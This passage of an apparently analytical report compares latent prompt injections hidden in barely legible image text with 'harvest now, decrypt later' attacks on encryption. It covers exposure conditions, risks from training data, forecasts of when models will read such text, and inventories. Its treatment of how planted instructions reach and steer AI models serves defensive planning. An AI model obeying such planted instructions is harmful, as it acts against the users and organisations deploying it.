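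These figures measure text of any kind, and nearly all of it is presumably ordinary, such as product names and text on book covers. If instructions to AI were as common in these images as on web pages, at 8 per million, LAION-2B would contain roughly 9,000. This number is hypothetical because nobody has measured the real rate. The estimate of one half comes from text-detection software, which misses text it can't make out.

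Ordinary text in training images teaches models to read, as it did with CLIP. Training data can therefore make a latent injection readable even if the data doesn't contain that injection.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model can learn the message in illegible text during training. In the 2025 poisoning study, the models received every character of the planted documents. If letters in an image are so blurred that the encoder produces nearly the same numbers for different messages, the model can learn almost nothing about the message. A better encoder might extract more from the same image, but it would still be unclear whether the model learned to follow the instruction or only that such text exists.

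Illegible text could also enter training indirectly when developers process old images with newer models. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, used a vision-language model to write new captions for about 1.3 billion web images. If a better model repeated the exercise, it might read a line that the first one missed and copy it into the new caption, where it would become ordinary training text. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a planted instruction has entered training this way.

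## How far does the comparison with post-quantum encryption hold?

An encrypted message copied today and an instruction planted today can both be harmless for years, then become dangerous once a new technology can read them. Governments and companies are already preparing for the encryption problem, so it is a natural guide to dealing with planted instructions. But new encryption can't protect messages that an attacker has already copied, while a model that stops obeying planted instructions is safe from old ones as well as new ones.

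### How a quantum computer would break encryption

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In RSA, one of the most widely used systems, the public key includes a large number that is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. If the large number has several hundred digits, no published method lets an ordinary computer find the primes in a practical amount of time.

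Barzen and Leymann (2024), in *Post-Quantum Security*, explain how to turn this into a problem that suits a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. If a number a is raised to successive powers and each result is divided by n, the remainders eventually repeat. The length of the repeating cycle is the period, p.

For example, take n = 15 and a = 2. The powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, and their remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and so on, so the period is 4. Raising 2 to half the period gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the two factors of 15. In general, a factor of n comes from

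gcd(a^(p/2) − 1, n) or gcd(a^(p/2) + 1, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If the period is odd, or the result is just 1 or n, a different choice of a may work.

For the numbers in real keys, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. Shor's algorithm, published in the 1990s, would find it quickly on a large enough quantum computer. The algorithm would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main type of public-key system. Bouke (2026), in *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, points out that the systems for exchanging keys and for signing documents would therefore fail together.

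Public-key methods usually protect only a short key. The two sides then use that key to encrypt the message with a symmetric cipher, which encrypts and decrypts with the same key. According to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues, 2026), symmetric ciphers stay secure if their keys are twice as long. An attacker with a quantum computer would therefore target the key exchange.

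### Copying now, decrypting later

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) divides "harvest now, decrypt later" into three phases: an attacker captures encrypted traffic now, stores it, and decrypts it once a capable quantum computer exists. Blockchains are an extreme case because their records are public and permanent. Anyone can copy them, and changing the algorithm later doesn't protect old entries.

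Blanco-Romero and colleagues simulated the whole attack on four common internet protocols. Their software supplied the keys that a quantum computer would recover, and those keys were enough to decrypt the recorded traffic in every case.

The researchers also calculated the cost of harvesting, which most discussions of the threat leave out. At cloud prices, storing 1% of the world's internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year, and storing all of it $107 billion. An attacker who kept adding 1% of traffic for ten years would spend roughly $10 billion to $100 billion in total. Magnetic tape is cheaper. At the researchers' price of $5.25 per terabyte, the tape for one year of a 1% harvest would cost about $460 million.

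Blanco-Romero and colleagues call storage "economically trivial" for a state, so their figures give little reason to doubt the threat. Judging by those figures, few other attackers could harvest traffic on this scale, though someone interested in a single company would need far less storage. The figures also exclude the cost of intercepting the traffic, for example by tapping fibre-optic cables, which they describe as substantial but do not estimate.

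Decryption may limit attackers more than storage does. With some older settings of TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, an attacker who breaks a server's private key can decrypt every session protected with it. Newer versions normally create a fresh key for each session, so an attacker has to run a separate quantum computation for each one. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, can also change keys during a session. In one test, frequent changes split a 5-megabyte transfer into 37 separately protected parts and added only 2.1% to the data an attacker would have to store. If each key took an hour to break, decrypting the whole transfer would take 37 hours, so an attacker would have to choose which messages to decrypt.

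### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a researcher in quantum computing, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is moving too slowly. Let X be the number of years its data must stay secret, Y the years it needs to replace its encryption, and Z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Some of its data is at risk if

X + Y > Z

Suppose an organisation's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is 12 years away. Since 10 + 5 is more than 12, the organisation is already late, even if it starts migrating today. Records it sends in year 5, just before it finishes, must stay secret until year 15, three years after the quantum computer arrives.

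But only records sent with the old encryption after year 2 are at risk. A record sent today needs protection only until year 10, two years before anyone can decrypt it. To protect every record, the organisation would have to finish migrating within two years. Blanco-Romero and colleagues overstate the inequality when they write that capture today "guarantees future compromise" whenever X is greater than Z − Y. For a record sent today, that is true only if X alone is greater than Z. Medical records that must stay secret for 25 to 50 years would meet this stricter condition, so they are already exposed.

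Y can be long because systems depend on one another. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) represents a migration as a network of components. A program may have to wait for the software library it uses, and two programs that communicate may have to switch at the same time. The paper shows that large systems tend to have many such dependencies, which limits how much of the work can happen in parallel. It also mentions that the internet's move from the IPv4 addressing system to IPv6 took more than 20 years.

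Organisations can shorten Y if they have a strong enough reason. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the United States had brought its deadline for federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

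The companies withheld their methods and did not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit the weaknesses. If an attacker would not need one, some data could become readable before such a machine exists. Z would then depend on progress in mathematics as well as hardware, which would make it even harder to predict.

### Ranking systems by the cost of delay

Mosca's inequality gives only a yes or no, which doesn't help an organisation decide which of its systems to fix first. In October 2026, Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, proposed ranking them by the expected loss from each further year of waiting. Leaving aside an optional discount for future losses, the formula is

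cost of delay = λV + rhI

The first term covers ordinary theft, where λ is the yearly rate of theft and V is the resulting loss. The second covers harvesting, where r is the value of the new data the system handles each year and h is the share of it an attacker can record. I is the probability that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken it.

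Suppose a hypothetical system has a theft rate of 0.05 a year and a possible loss of $1 million. Ordinary theft then costs $50,000 a year on average. If the system also handles new data worth $1 million a year, if an attacker can record half of it, and if I is 0.4, each year of delay adds $200,000 in future quantum losses. The total is $250,000 a year, which managers can compare with the cost of leaving any other security problem unfixed.

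Shaw applied the method to four publicly available software systems. Three of them hold records like those of a real organisation, and the table shows a key type of data from each.

| Data | Ordinary theft, per year | Harvesting, per year | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations in a national identity system | $10,000 | $800,700 | Sixth to first |
| Off-site backups in a medical system | $100,000 | $431,600 | Eighth to fourth |
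| Off-site backups in a banking system | $100,000 | $232,300 | None |

These amounts are illustrative, because Shaw assumed the inputs from public documentation and had no data on actual losses. In three of the four systems, adding a harvesting term changed the ranking less than plausible disagreement about the inputs did. The clear exception was the identity system, whose data must stay secret for decades.

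The quantum computer's arrival date explained 3–17% of the uncertainty in the harvesting term for the main types of data, while the data's value and the rate at which new data arrived explained 73–91%. One reason is that if data must stay secret for 30 to 50 years, a capable machine will very likely arrive within that time, so the exact date matters less. Much planted text, by contrast, may disappear within months, so whether a better model arrives in one year or three could determine whether it ever reads a particular item.

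### What copied messages and planted text have in common

The rest of the comparison is an argument, not a published finding. In both cases, people can prepare an attack before the capability it needs exists, and nobody knows when that capability will arrive. Defences can also take years to prepare, so an organisation that waits for proof of danger may start too late. A single advance can affect many organisations at once, such as a quantum computer that breaks a common encryption system or a new model that thousands of companies adopt.

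Planting text is much cheaper than harvesting traffic. Someone harvesting traffic has to intercept it and pay to store it, but someone who plants an instruction can leave the storage to a website, preprint server or archive.

Planted text is also much less likely to work. An attacker who has the key to a copied message can always decrypt it, as the simulations by Blanco-Romero and colleagues confirmed. A model that reads an instruction may still not follow it, and models followed real injections from the web in only 1.6% of runs.

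### When a planted instruction is dangerous

Mosca's inequality needs changing before it can apply to planted text. Consider an instruction that someone plants today, and count all times in years from now. Let Z be the time when an organisation deploys a model that can read the instruction, P the time when the item disappears, and Y the time when the organisation has a working defence. The organisation is exposed from Z until either P or Y, whichever comes first. There is no exposure at all unless

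Z < P and Z < Y

If P = 4, Y = 2 and Z = 1, the organisation is exposed for one year. The new model can read the instruction from year 1, and the defence blocks the instruction from year 2, although the text stays online until year 4. If the defence is ready in year 1, the organisation is not exposed, because the defence is in place when the model arrives.

The same numbers can give very different results for encryption. In this table, "lifetime" means how many years a message must stay secret or a planted item lasts.

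| Lifetime | Preparation | New capability | Copied messages | Item planted today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | In 12 years | At risk (10 + 5 > 12) | Not exposed |
| 4 years | 2 years | In 1 year | At risk (4 + 2 > 1) | Exposed for 1 year |
| 4 years | 1 year | In 1 year | At risk (4 + 1 > 1) | Not exposed |

Mosca's inequality adds the migration time, Y, to the lifetime because the organisation keeps sending messages until the migration ends, and no later migration can protect the copies an attacker has made of them. For planted text, Y only has to be shorter than the time until the new model arrives. A defence that is working by then stops every planted instruction the model reads, however long ago someone planted it.

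So far, this covers only a single item. If people keep planting new ones, P no longer limits the exposure. Suppose that each item lasts six months, with Z = 1 and Y = 2 as before. An item planted today will have gone before the new model arrives. But one planted nine months from now will last until month 15, and the model will be able to read it for the last three of those months. Others will replace it, so the organisation is exposed for the whole year between Z and Y, and the condition becomes simply

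Z < Y

Waiting for old injections to disappear is therefore a poor plan. Many vanish from the web within months, but the surveys suggest people keep adding more.

The condition also assumes that a defence works completely. If David C's doubts about a full fix are right, Y never arrives in this strict sense. A partial defence would make each item less likely to cause harm but would not end the exposure.

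### Damage that a later defence can't undo

In two situations, planted text is more like a copied message. The first is when the damage has already happened. If an agent has obeyed an instruction to send private files to a stranger, a defence installed the next day won't get them back.

The second is training data, because any effect of planted text becomes part of the model. Filtering the model's later inputs doesn't remove that effect, so the developer may have to retrain or replace the model. The defence therefore has to be in place before training starts, which may be months before deployment. This risk remains untested for text that a model can't read during training.

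Archives cause a milder version of the same problem. They keep copies of deleted pages, so P should be the time when the last copy that a system might use disappears, not when the original does. But a working defence would still stop an archived instruction, unlike a trained-in effect.

### Who installs the new capability

With encryption, the attacker gets the new capability. A government could build a large quantum computer in secret, so defenders might not know that one already exists. With planted text, the organisation at risk or its supplier installs the better model. They can test it before connecting it to email or company files, and they can postpone the upgrade.

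The organisation therefore has some control over Z. In the example with Z = 1 and Y = 2, it could avoid the exposure by keeping its old model for another year. But it would also go a year without the new model's other improvements, which might include better resistance to injections in plain text.

This control has limits. Model suppliers can change how a model receives images without changing the name of a setting, as OpenAI did with "auto". Tests can show that a new model reads smaller or fainter text, but they can't find every planted item the model might encounter. Attackers can test new instructions on a public model from the day of its release, while organisations are still testing their defences. An organisation also can't choose when its customers or suppliers upgrade their agents, even if those agents handle its data.

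### Replacement algorithms and their assumptions

Organisations that use vulnerable encryption can move to three post-quantum standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. According to Bouke, ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, also for signatures, relies only on the security of a cryptographic hash.

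Barzen and Leymann explain the lattice problem using linear equations. A computer can easily solve a set of them, but adding a small random error to each makes the solution very hard to find. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on the assumption that no efficient method of finding it exists, even for a quantum computer. Because the assumption is explicit, mathematicians can try to disprove it.

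Some of these attempts succeed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, another signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use.

In November, Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. This attack is separate from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, which do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Otto quoted Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long run.

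The attack is nowhere near practical. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The attack shows that enlarging each component of a scheme adds less security than expected, but the two standards increase security by using more components of the same size.

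Experts gave slightly different advice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advised organisations already using the standards to change nothing for now, and those planning to adopt them to watch for further guidance. CIRG recommended continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It also encouraged organisations to combine schemes that are based on different mathematics and to make each scheme easy to replace.

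Prompt injection has no fix equivalent to post-quantum encryption. Nobody has identified a mathematical problem that an attacker would have to solve to make a model follow planted instructions. An organisation can finish replacing its old encryption and check that every system uses the new standard, but switching to a more resistant model only reduces how often the model follows planted instructions in tests, and the organisation has to repeat those tests for each new model.

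## Can anyone forecast when hidden text will become readable?

Nobody can yet reliably predict when models will be able to read a particular kind of hidden text. Forecasters have worked for much longer on a similar question, when a quantum computer will break today's encryption, and their planning dates still moved by several years in 2026. Their methods support only weak predictions about when hidden text will become readable. They do support a firm prediction that no future model will be able to read letters from an image that keeps no trace of what the letters were.

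### Asking experts

Nearly every year since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have asked specialists how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can break a 2048-bit RSA key, a common size, in 24 hours. In their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts' estimates averaged 28–49% for such a machine within 10 years and 51–70% within 15.

The results are ranges because the experts choose a band of probabilities, not a single number. The lower figure is the result if they all meant the bottom of their band, and the higher figure is the result if they all meant the top. The middle band runs from 30% to 70%, so an expert who puts the probability at 35% gives the same answer as one who puts it at 65%.

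The previous survey, summarised in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), put the 10-year chance at 19–34%. Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum consulting firm, doubts that the rise means much. In a review also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Ivezic, 2026), he notes that the panel shrank from 32 people to 26 and argues that the average could move sharply if two or three people chose different probability bands.

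Even if three of the 26 experts had switched from 0% to 100%, the average would have risen by only 11.5 points. The higher figure rose by 15 points, so three such switches can't explain the whole rise. A change in who answered could explain more of it.

Ivezic's objection about timing is more serious. Several important results came out in the weeks after the survey closed, so its answers were out of date when Mosca and Piani published them. Nobody on the panel was based in China. Experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than those in the latest survey, so the estimates haven't moved steadily in one direction. Nobody can check the 10-year answers until the 2030s, so the experts get little feedback on their judgement.

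### Extrapolating from past machines

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, its equivalent of bits. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so long calculations combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extrapolated from hardware records instead of opinions. They took the highest qubit counts and lowest error rates that anyone had reported for superconducting machines, the most common type in their data, and assumed that both would keep improving exponentially. They then estimated how many logical qubits a machine with N physical qubits and an error rate of p could support:

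logical qubits = N / (4 × log(√10 × p / 10⁻¹⁸) / log(0.01 / p) + 1)²

At an error rate of 0.1%, the term in brackets is 63, so each logical qubit needs 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. Sevilla and Riedel assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take 4,100 logical qubits, or about 16 million physical qubits at this error rate. Their model gave a 90% chance that a machine capable of this would arrive between mid-2039 and mid-2058, with a median of early 2050.

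A typical run of the quantum computing model used only 11 record qubit counts and 6 record error rates, and leaving out machines from before 2014 made the predicted dates much earlier. In a test that withheld recent years' data and then predicted it, one of the ten results fell outside the model's 90% range, as expected from a well-calibrated model.

The model also gave less than a 5% chance of a first logical qubit before 2026. That forecast seems to have held under a strict definition of a logical qubit and failed under a looser one. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the best current machines at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about 100 logical ones. Those logical qubits presumably make far more errors than Sevilla and Riedel's formula allows, which is one in 10¹⁸ operations. By that formula, 1,200 physical qubits with a 0.1% error rate amount to only 0.3 of a logical qubit.

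### The machine that an attacker would need

Sevilla and Riedel assumed in their model that the required machine would stay the same size, but researchers have since found ways to use a much smaller one.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
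| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

The first estimate is from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours...* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) keeps the same hardware assumptions. Its method needs fewer qubits mainly because it uses approximate arithmetic, stores idle qubits more densely and has a more compact way of preparing the special quantum states that the calculation uses up, but the calculation takes longer.

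This reduction alone would move Sevilla and Riedel's median forecast from early 2050 to about 2043, even if hardware improved no faster than they expected. By their formula, a million physical qubits with a 0.1% error rate equal about 250 logical qubits, roughly a sixteenth of the 4,100 they assumed. Their median dates, early 2030 for one logical qubit and early 2050 for 4,100, imply that the number doubles about every 20 months. A target 16 times smaller needs four fewer doublings, so it would be reached nearly seven years earlier.

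The estimates from 2026 are harder to compare. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowered the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits by assuming that each qubit can interact with more distant ones. The March estimate comes from a Google paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). It describes the Pinnacle design as potentially harder to build, and half a million simpler qubits as more feasible. Google withheld details of its method. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent group published a construction in June that requires similar resources.

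Even the March estimate requires a machine about 400 times larger than any that exists. But each estimate shows only that a machine of a certain size would be enough, and doesn't rule out a method that needs a smaller one. The requirement can therefore fall suddenly without any progress in hardware.

### How planning dates moved

Until recently, many people assumed that a code-breaking quantum computer would arrive by 2035, according to *Don't throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026), a post on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. In March 2026, in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, Google set a 2029 deadline for replacing its vulnerable cryptography. The deadline is not a prediction that such a computer will exist in 2029, but Google set it in response to progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the computer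 required.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda also switched from 2035 to 2029. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, admitted to not understanding all the physics and relied on the warnings of people who did. Valsorda argued that defenders should ask whether they can rule out a quantum computer that can break the encryption by 2030, not whether one is likely, because so many people depend on the encryption that even a small chance is enough reason to act.

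In December 2026, planning dates moved for a reason that a forecaster tracking only quantum hardware would have missed. Anthropic and OpenAI announced that month that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of the encryption while testing AI models. The weaknesses had always been there. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory from the US National Security Agency that listed the discoveries alongside quantum computing as a threat and urged immediately speeding up the move to new encryption.

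### Surveys and straight lines for hidden text

Experts could answer a survey about hidden text too, but the question would need to be as specific as the one about RSA-2048. "When will AI read hidden text?" has no single answer, because models already read some of it. The survey would also go out of date quickly, since companies release several new models a year. But forecasters could check one-year predictions and learn from their mistakes.

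Extrapolation needs a series of measurements. The best available are the eye-chart thresholds from *Hawkeye*, the smallest letter heights at which models still read 90% of characters. Five models have both an individual threshold and a known release date, from GPT-4o (7.2 pixels, May 2024) to GPT-5 (6.3 pixels, August 2025). The best-fitting straight line through all five is

threshold = 7.1 − 0.071 × months since May 2024

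The predicted dates depend heavily on which models the forecaster includes.

| Models used | Change per year | Reaches 5 pixels | Reaches 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.85 pixels | Late 2026 | Around the end of 2027 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | −1.3 pixels | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | −0.7 pixels | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| The four from 2025 | +0.3 pixels | Never | Never |

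Models improved faster than all four lines projected. In 2025, Qwen3-VL could already read letters about 5 pixels high. The downward slope also depends entirely on including GPT-4o. Without it, the line slopes upward, which would mean models were getting worse at reading.

The choice of models is also biased. *Hawkeye* gives individual thresholds only for the older or weaker models and groups the rest at about 5 pixels, so a line through the individual figures tracks the models that lagged behind the best. Sevilla and Riedel avoided a similar problem by using only record results. Doing the same here would leave only three records: 7.2, 6.0 and about 5 pixels.

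Progress may also slow below 5 pixels. A capital E has three bars with two gaps between them, so drawing it in plain black and white takes at least five rows of pixels. Shades of grey can preserve some detail in a smaller letter, but less as it shrinks. The straight line through all five models doesn't account for this limit, and it reaches a letter height of zero in 2032, which is impossible.

The eye charts therefore suggest that new models will usually read slightly smaller clean print than 2024 models could. For blurred text in real scenes, *Hawkeye* gives only a general figure of about 20 pixels, so there is no series of measurements to extrapolate from.

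### What no later model can recover

A threshold is like an estimate of the quantum computer required: it shows what current methods need, and a better method may need less. The only hard limit is the information that remains in the image. If T is the hidden text, X is the original image and g(X) is the image after resizing, then

I(T; g(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

where I measures how much an image reveals about the text. Resizing can remove information about the text but can't add any.

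Suppose software shrinks a letter to a single pixel, whose shade is the average of the letter and its background. In many simple typefaces, b, d, p and q are the same shape, flipped or rotated, so all four produce the same shade. No model can tell from that pixel which of the four it was. A model may still guess the letter from the surrounding words, which works better for a common phrase than for a password.

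Whether hidden text can become readable depends on where the detail is lost. If the stored file is too coarse, the text can't be recovered unless a better copy exists. If the file is sharp and only the software that prepares it for the model shrinks it, the text can become readable as soon as the supplier changes that software. Forecasters can't predict that date from trends in model ability, because it depends on a company's decision about cost and image size.

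Hidden text has survived resizing if a person or a specially trained model can read it in the resized image. If two different messages produce exactly the same pixels, the difference between them is lost. When neither test settles the matter, a forecaster should leave the question open, because a failure by today's models doesn't prove that the text is unrecoverable.

Even if a picture contains enough information for a model to read its hidden text, we can't predict from that when a model will read it. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* reports that shrinking its Squint Text pictures to 40 by 40 pixels raised the untrained Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.5 to 68.6. Shrinking added no information, so the original pictures already contained what the model needed to read much of the text. The model lacked a way to use that information, and no one could tell from the pictures when a developer would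 supply one.

### Signs that a model is close to reading

If a model can read hidden text only with help, its successor may be able to read it unaided. The Squint Text results allow a rough test of this for five models.

| Model | Score on original pictures | Score at 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
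| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 6.3 |

The test's warning was correct for Qwen3.5-9B, since extra training later raised its score on the original pictures to 88.6, but this is only one case. The test gives no warning for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show that they are further from reading the text. Some models' image software may handle such small pictures poorly, and GPT-6 Astra often declined to answer.

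A model's internal activations may show that hidden text is becoming readable before its answers do. Classifiers could detect hidden text almost perfectly from Qwen3.5-9B's vision encoder while the model reported no text. Researchers could repeat this measurement on each new version of an open model to see whether the encoder starts to distinguish individual letters before the model's answers improve. If it usually does, the typical delay would indicate how much warning defenders can expect. Nobody yet knows whether that delay is weeks or years.

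A developer can run such checks on its own models before release, but outsiders normally have no access to the internals of commercial models. Some internal measurements would also give no warning. *Hawkeye* examined attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of an image as it writes. The smaller model attended to 85% of the text regions before its extra training and 84% afterwards, although it read many more words after the training. The balance of attention among those regions did change. On frames with small text, about 6.5 percentage points of attention moved away from the large print, and the model read more additional words on frames where more attention moved.

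### Gradual progress and single training runs

Anyone who extrapolates along a straight line or an exponential curve assumes that progress will be smooth. Sevilla and Riedel cite a review of 37 technologies that found a clear jump in about a third of the trends and put the chance of a jump in any one trend at about 0.1% a year. They didn't include such jumps in their model.

A jump is probably much more likely for hidden text, because a developer can cause one by training on it. One training run more than tripled Qwen3.5-9B's score on Squint Text. The first stage of Hawkeye's training took 420 steps, about two passes through a small dataset.

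Suppose that each new model has a 5% chance of including training on some unusual style of text. This figure is invented. If companies release 12 models in a year, the chance that at least one of them includes the training is

1 − (1 − 0.05)¹² = 46%

An organisation that installs only three of those models has a 14% chance of getting one that does. Forecasters therefore have to specify whether they mean any model in the world or only the ones a particular organisation uses.

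Smooth progress is more plausible for small, clean print. Reading documents is a common commercial use, so many developers already train for it, and the remaining gap is about a pixel. Text in unusual styles is more likely to stay unreadable for a long time and then become readable within one release, so a long run of failed tests is weak evidence that the next model will also fail.

### Why progress on text may not carry over

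A forecaster might also be tempted to extrapolate from the general progress of language models. One measure of that progress is loss, which reflects how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If the probability rises to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51.

A model can get better at predicting ordinary text while its vision encoder and image software stay the same, so a faster fall in loss on ordinary text doesn't mean hidden text will become readable sooner. If the encoder doesn't pass on which letter is present, better text prediction can only help the model guess the letter.

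The reading tests also show little connection with general ability. On 4-pixel letters, for example, GPT-6 Astra did no better than the older Qwen3-VL-235B.

Lower loss could still help models read hidden text. A model that predicts language better can fill in more missing letters when part of a word is legible. And if better models speed up AI research, developers may find it easier to design and carry out training runs like Hawkeye's. Both are reasons to take early dates more seriously and to test more often, but there is no known way to calculate from a fall in loss how much the smallest letter height a model can read will change.

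### A forecast that someone can score

A useful forecast has to be specific enough that people who disagree about it will later agree on whether it came true. The following example is about ordinary small print and uses invented probabilities.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Model class | Any model on general sale from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, looking at each image once |
| Text condition | Clean printed letters that are 4 pixels high when they reach the vision encoder |
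| Accuracy | At least 90% of characters correct |
| Date | By 31 December 2027 |
| Probability that this happens | 60% |
| Probability of obedience, if it happens | 10% that the model follows harmless test instructions at that size in more than 1% of trials |

Each part prevents a later dispute about the result. "Looking at each image once" excludes a model that succeeds only by zooming in. Measuring letter size at the encoder separates better reading from a change in image size. A forecaster interested in the whole system could measure it in the original file instead. The accuracy level matters because the best model in the *Hawkeye* test read 48% of characters at 4 pixels, which some people might already call reading.

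A forecast needs a separate probability for obedience because a model can learn to read a text without following it. If a model has a 60% chance of becoming able to read a hidden instruction, and a 10% chance of obeying it once it can, the chance of both is 6%. Reporting only the 60% would greatly overstate the danger, but the 6% alone would not show which step the forecaster considered unlikely.

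Anyone can then score the forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One result reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so the same person should make many forecasts, covering different sizes, styles and dates. The obedience forecast gets a score only if a model passes the reading test.

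## What should an organisation list before its models improve?

An organisation should list every way outside material reaches its AI models, which model last read that material, and what the system reading it can do. Organisations preparing for quantum computers begin with a similar list of where they use encryption. The US government ordered its agencies to compile these encryption lists in 2022, and they were still working on them in 2026. Because a complete list can take years, it makes sense to start with the systems that could do the most damage rather than wait until the list is finished.

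### What a cryptographic inventory records

A cryptographic inventory records which cryptography an organisation uses and where. The inventory in *A Framework for Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Hasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) includes algorithms, keys, certificates and software versions, along with the purpose of each system and the person responsible for it.

Migration to post-quantum encryption begins with an inventory because nobody can replace encryption they don't know about. *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Newhouse, Souppaya et al., 2023), a draft NIST guide, warns that the owners of a system often don't know which of its components contain cryptography. The cryptography may be inside an operating system, a car or a medical device.

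*Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Young, 2022), a memorandum from the White House budget office, required US agencies to submit an inventory by May 2023 and every year until 2035. Agencies had to start with their most sensitive systems and report nine items for each. These included the vulnerable algorithms, the length of their keys, who supplied the software, who hosted the system, and how long its data needed protection.

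A more detailed inventory can be a cryptographic bill of materials, a structured list of the cryptography in a piece of software. A software bill of materials lists the programs and their versions. Loebenberger and colleagues suggest using the two together, first to find a vulnerable protocol and then to find the program that needs updating. Even a small setup can produce tens of thousands of entries, and deciding which to work on first also requires knowing how exposed each component is and what else relies on it.

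*The PQC Migration Handbook*, a Dutch guide to adopting post-quantum cryptography, says organisations that urgently need to migrate should prepare a risk assessment and separate inventories of their cryptography, data and suppliers. It calls keeping track of cryptography a "no-regret move" because the record also helps with ordinary software bugs and expired certificates, so it would be useful even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

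### How complete inventories are

The first US inventories were due within six months of the order. More than three years later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) still scheduled inventory work for 2026 and 2027, including for the most important systems. Some of that work is routine updating, and the earlier inventories had already helped agencies identify old systems too difficult or expensive to migrate. But Vought also describes manual methods as "often insufficient" and tells agencies to automate where they can.

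In its *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA expected automated tools to collect at most three of the nine items. No known tool could determine how long data needed protection, which is the X in Mosca's inequality. Tools could also miss cryptography built into custom software, so agencies might have to ask their suppliers.

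Inventories also go out of date. In FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Stephen Hunt of HCLSoftware described inventories that go unused once an audit closes and are out of date a week after delivery. Hunt works for a software vendor and gave no figures. Newhouse, of NIST, added that agencies had received no new funding for the task.

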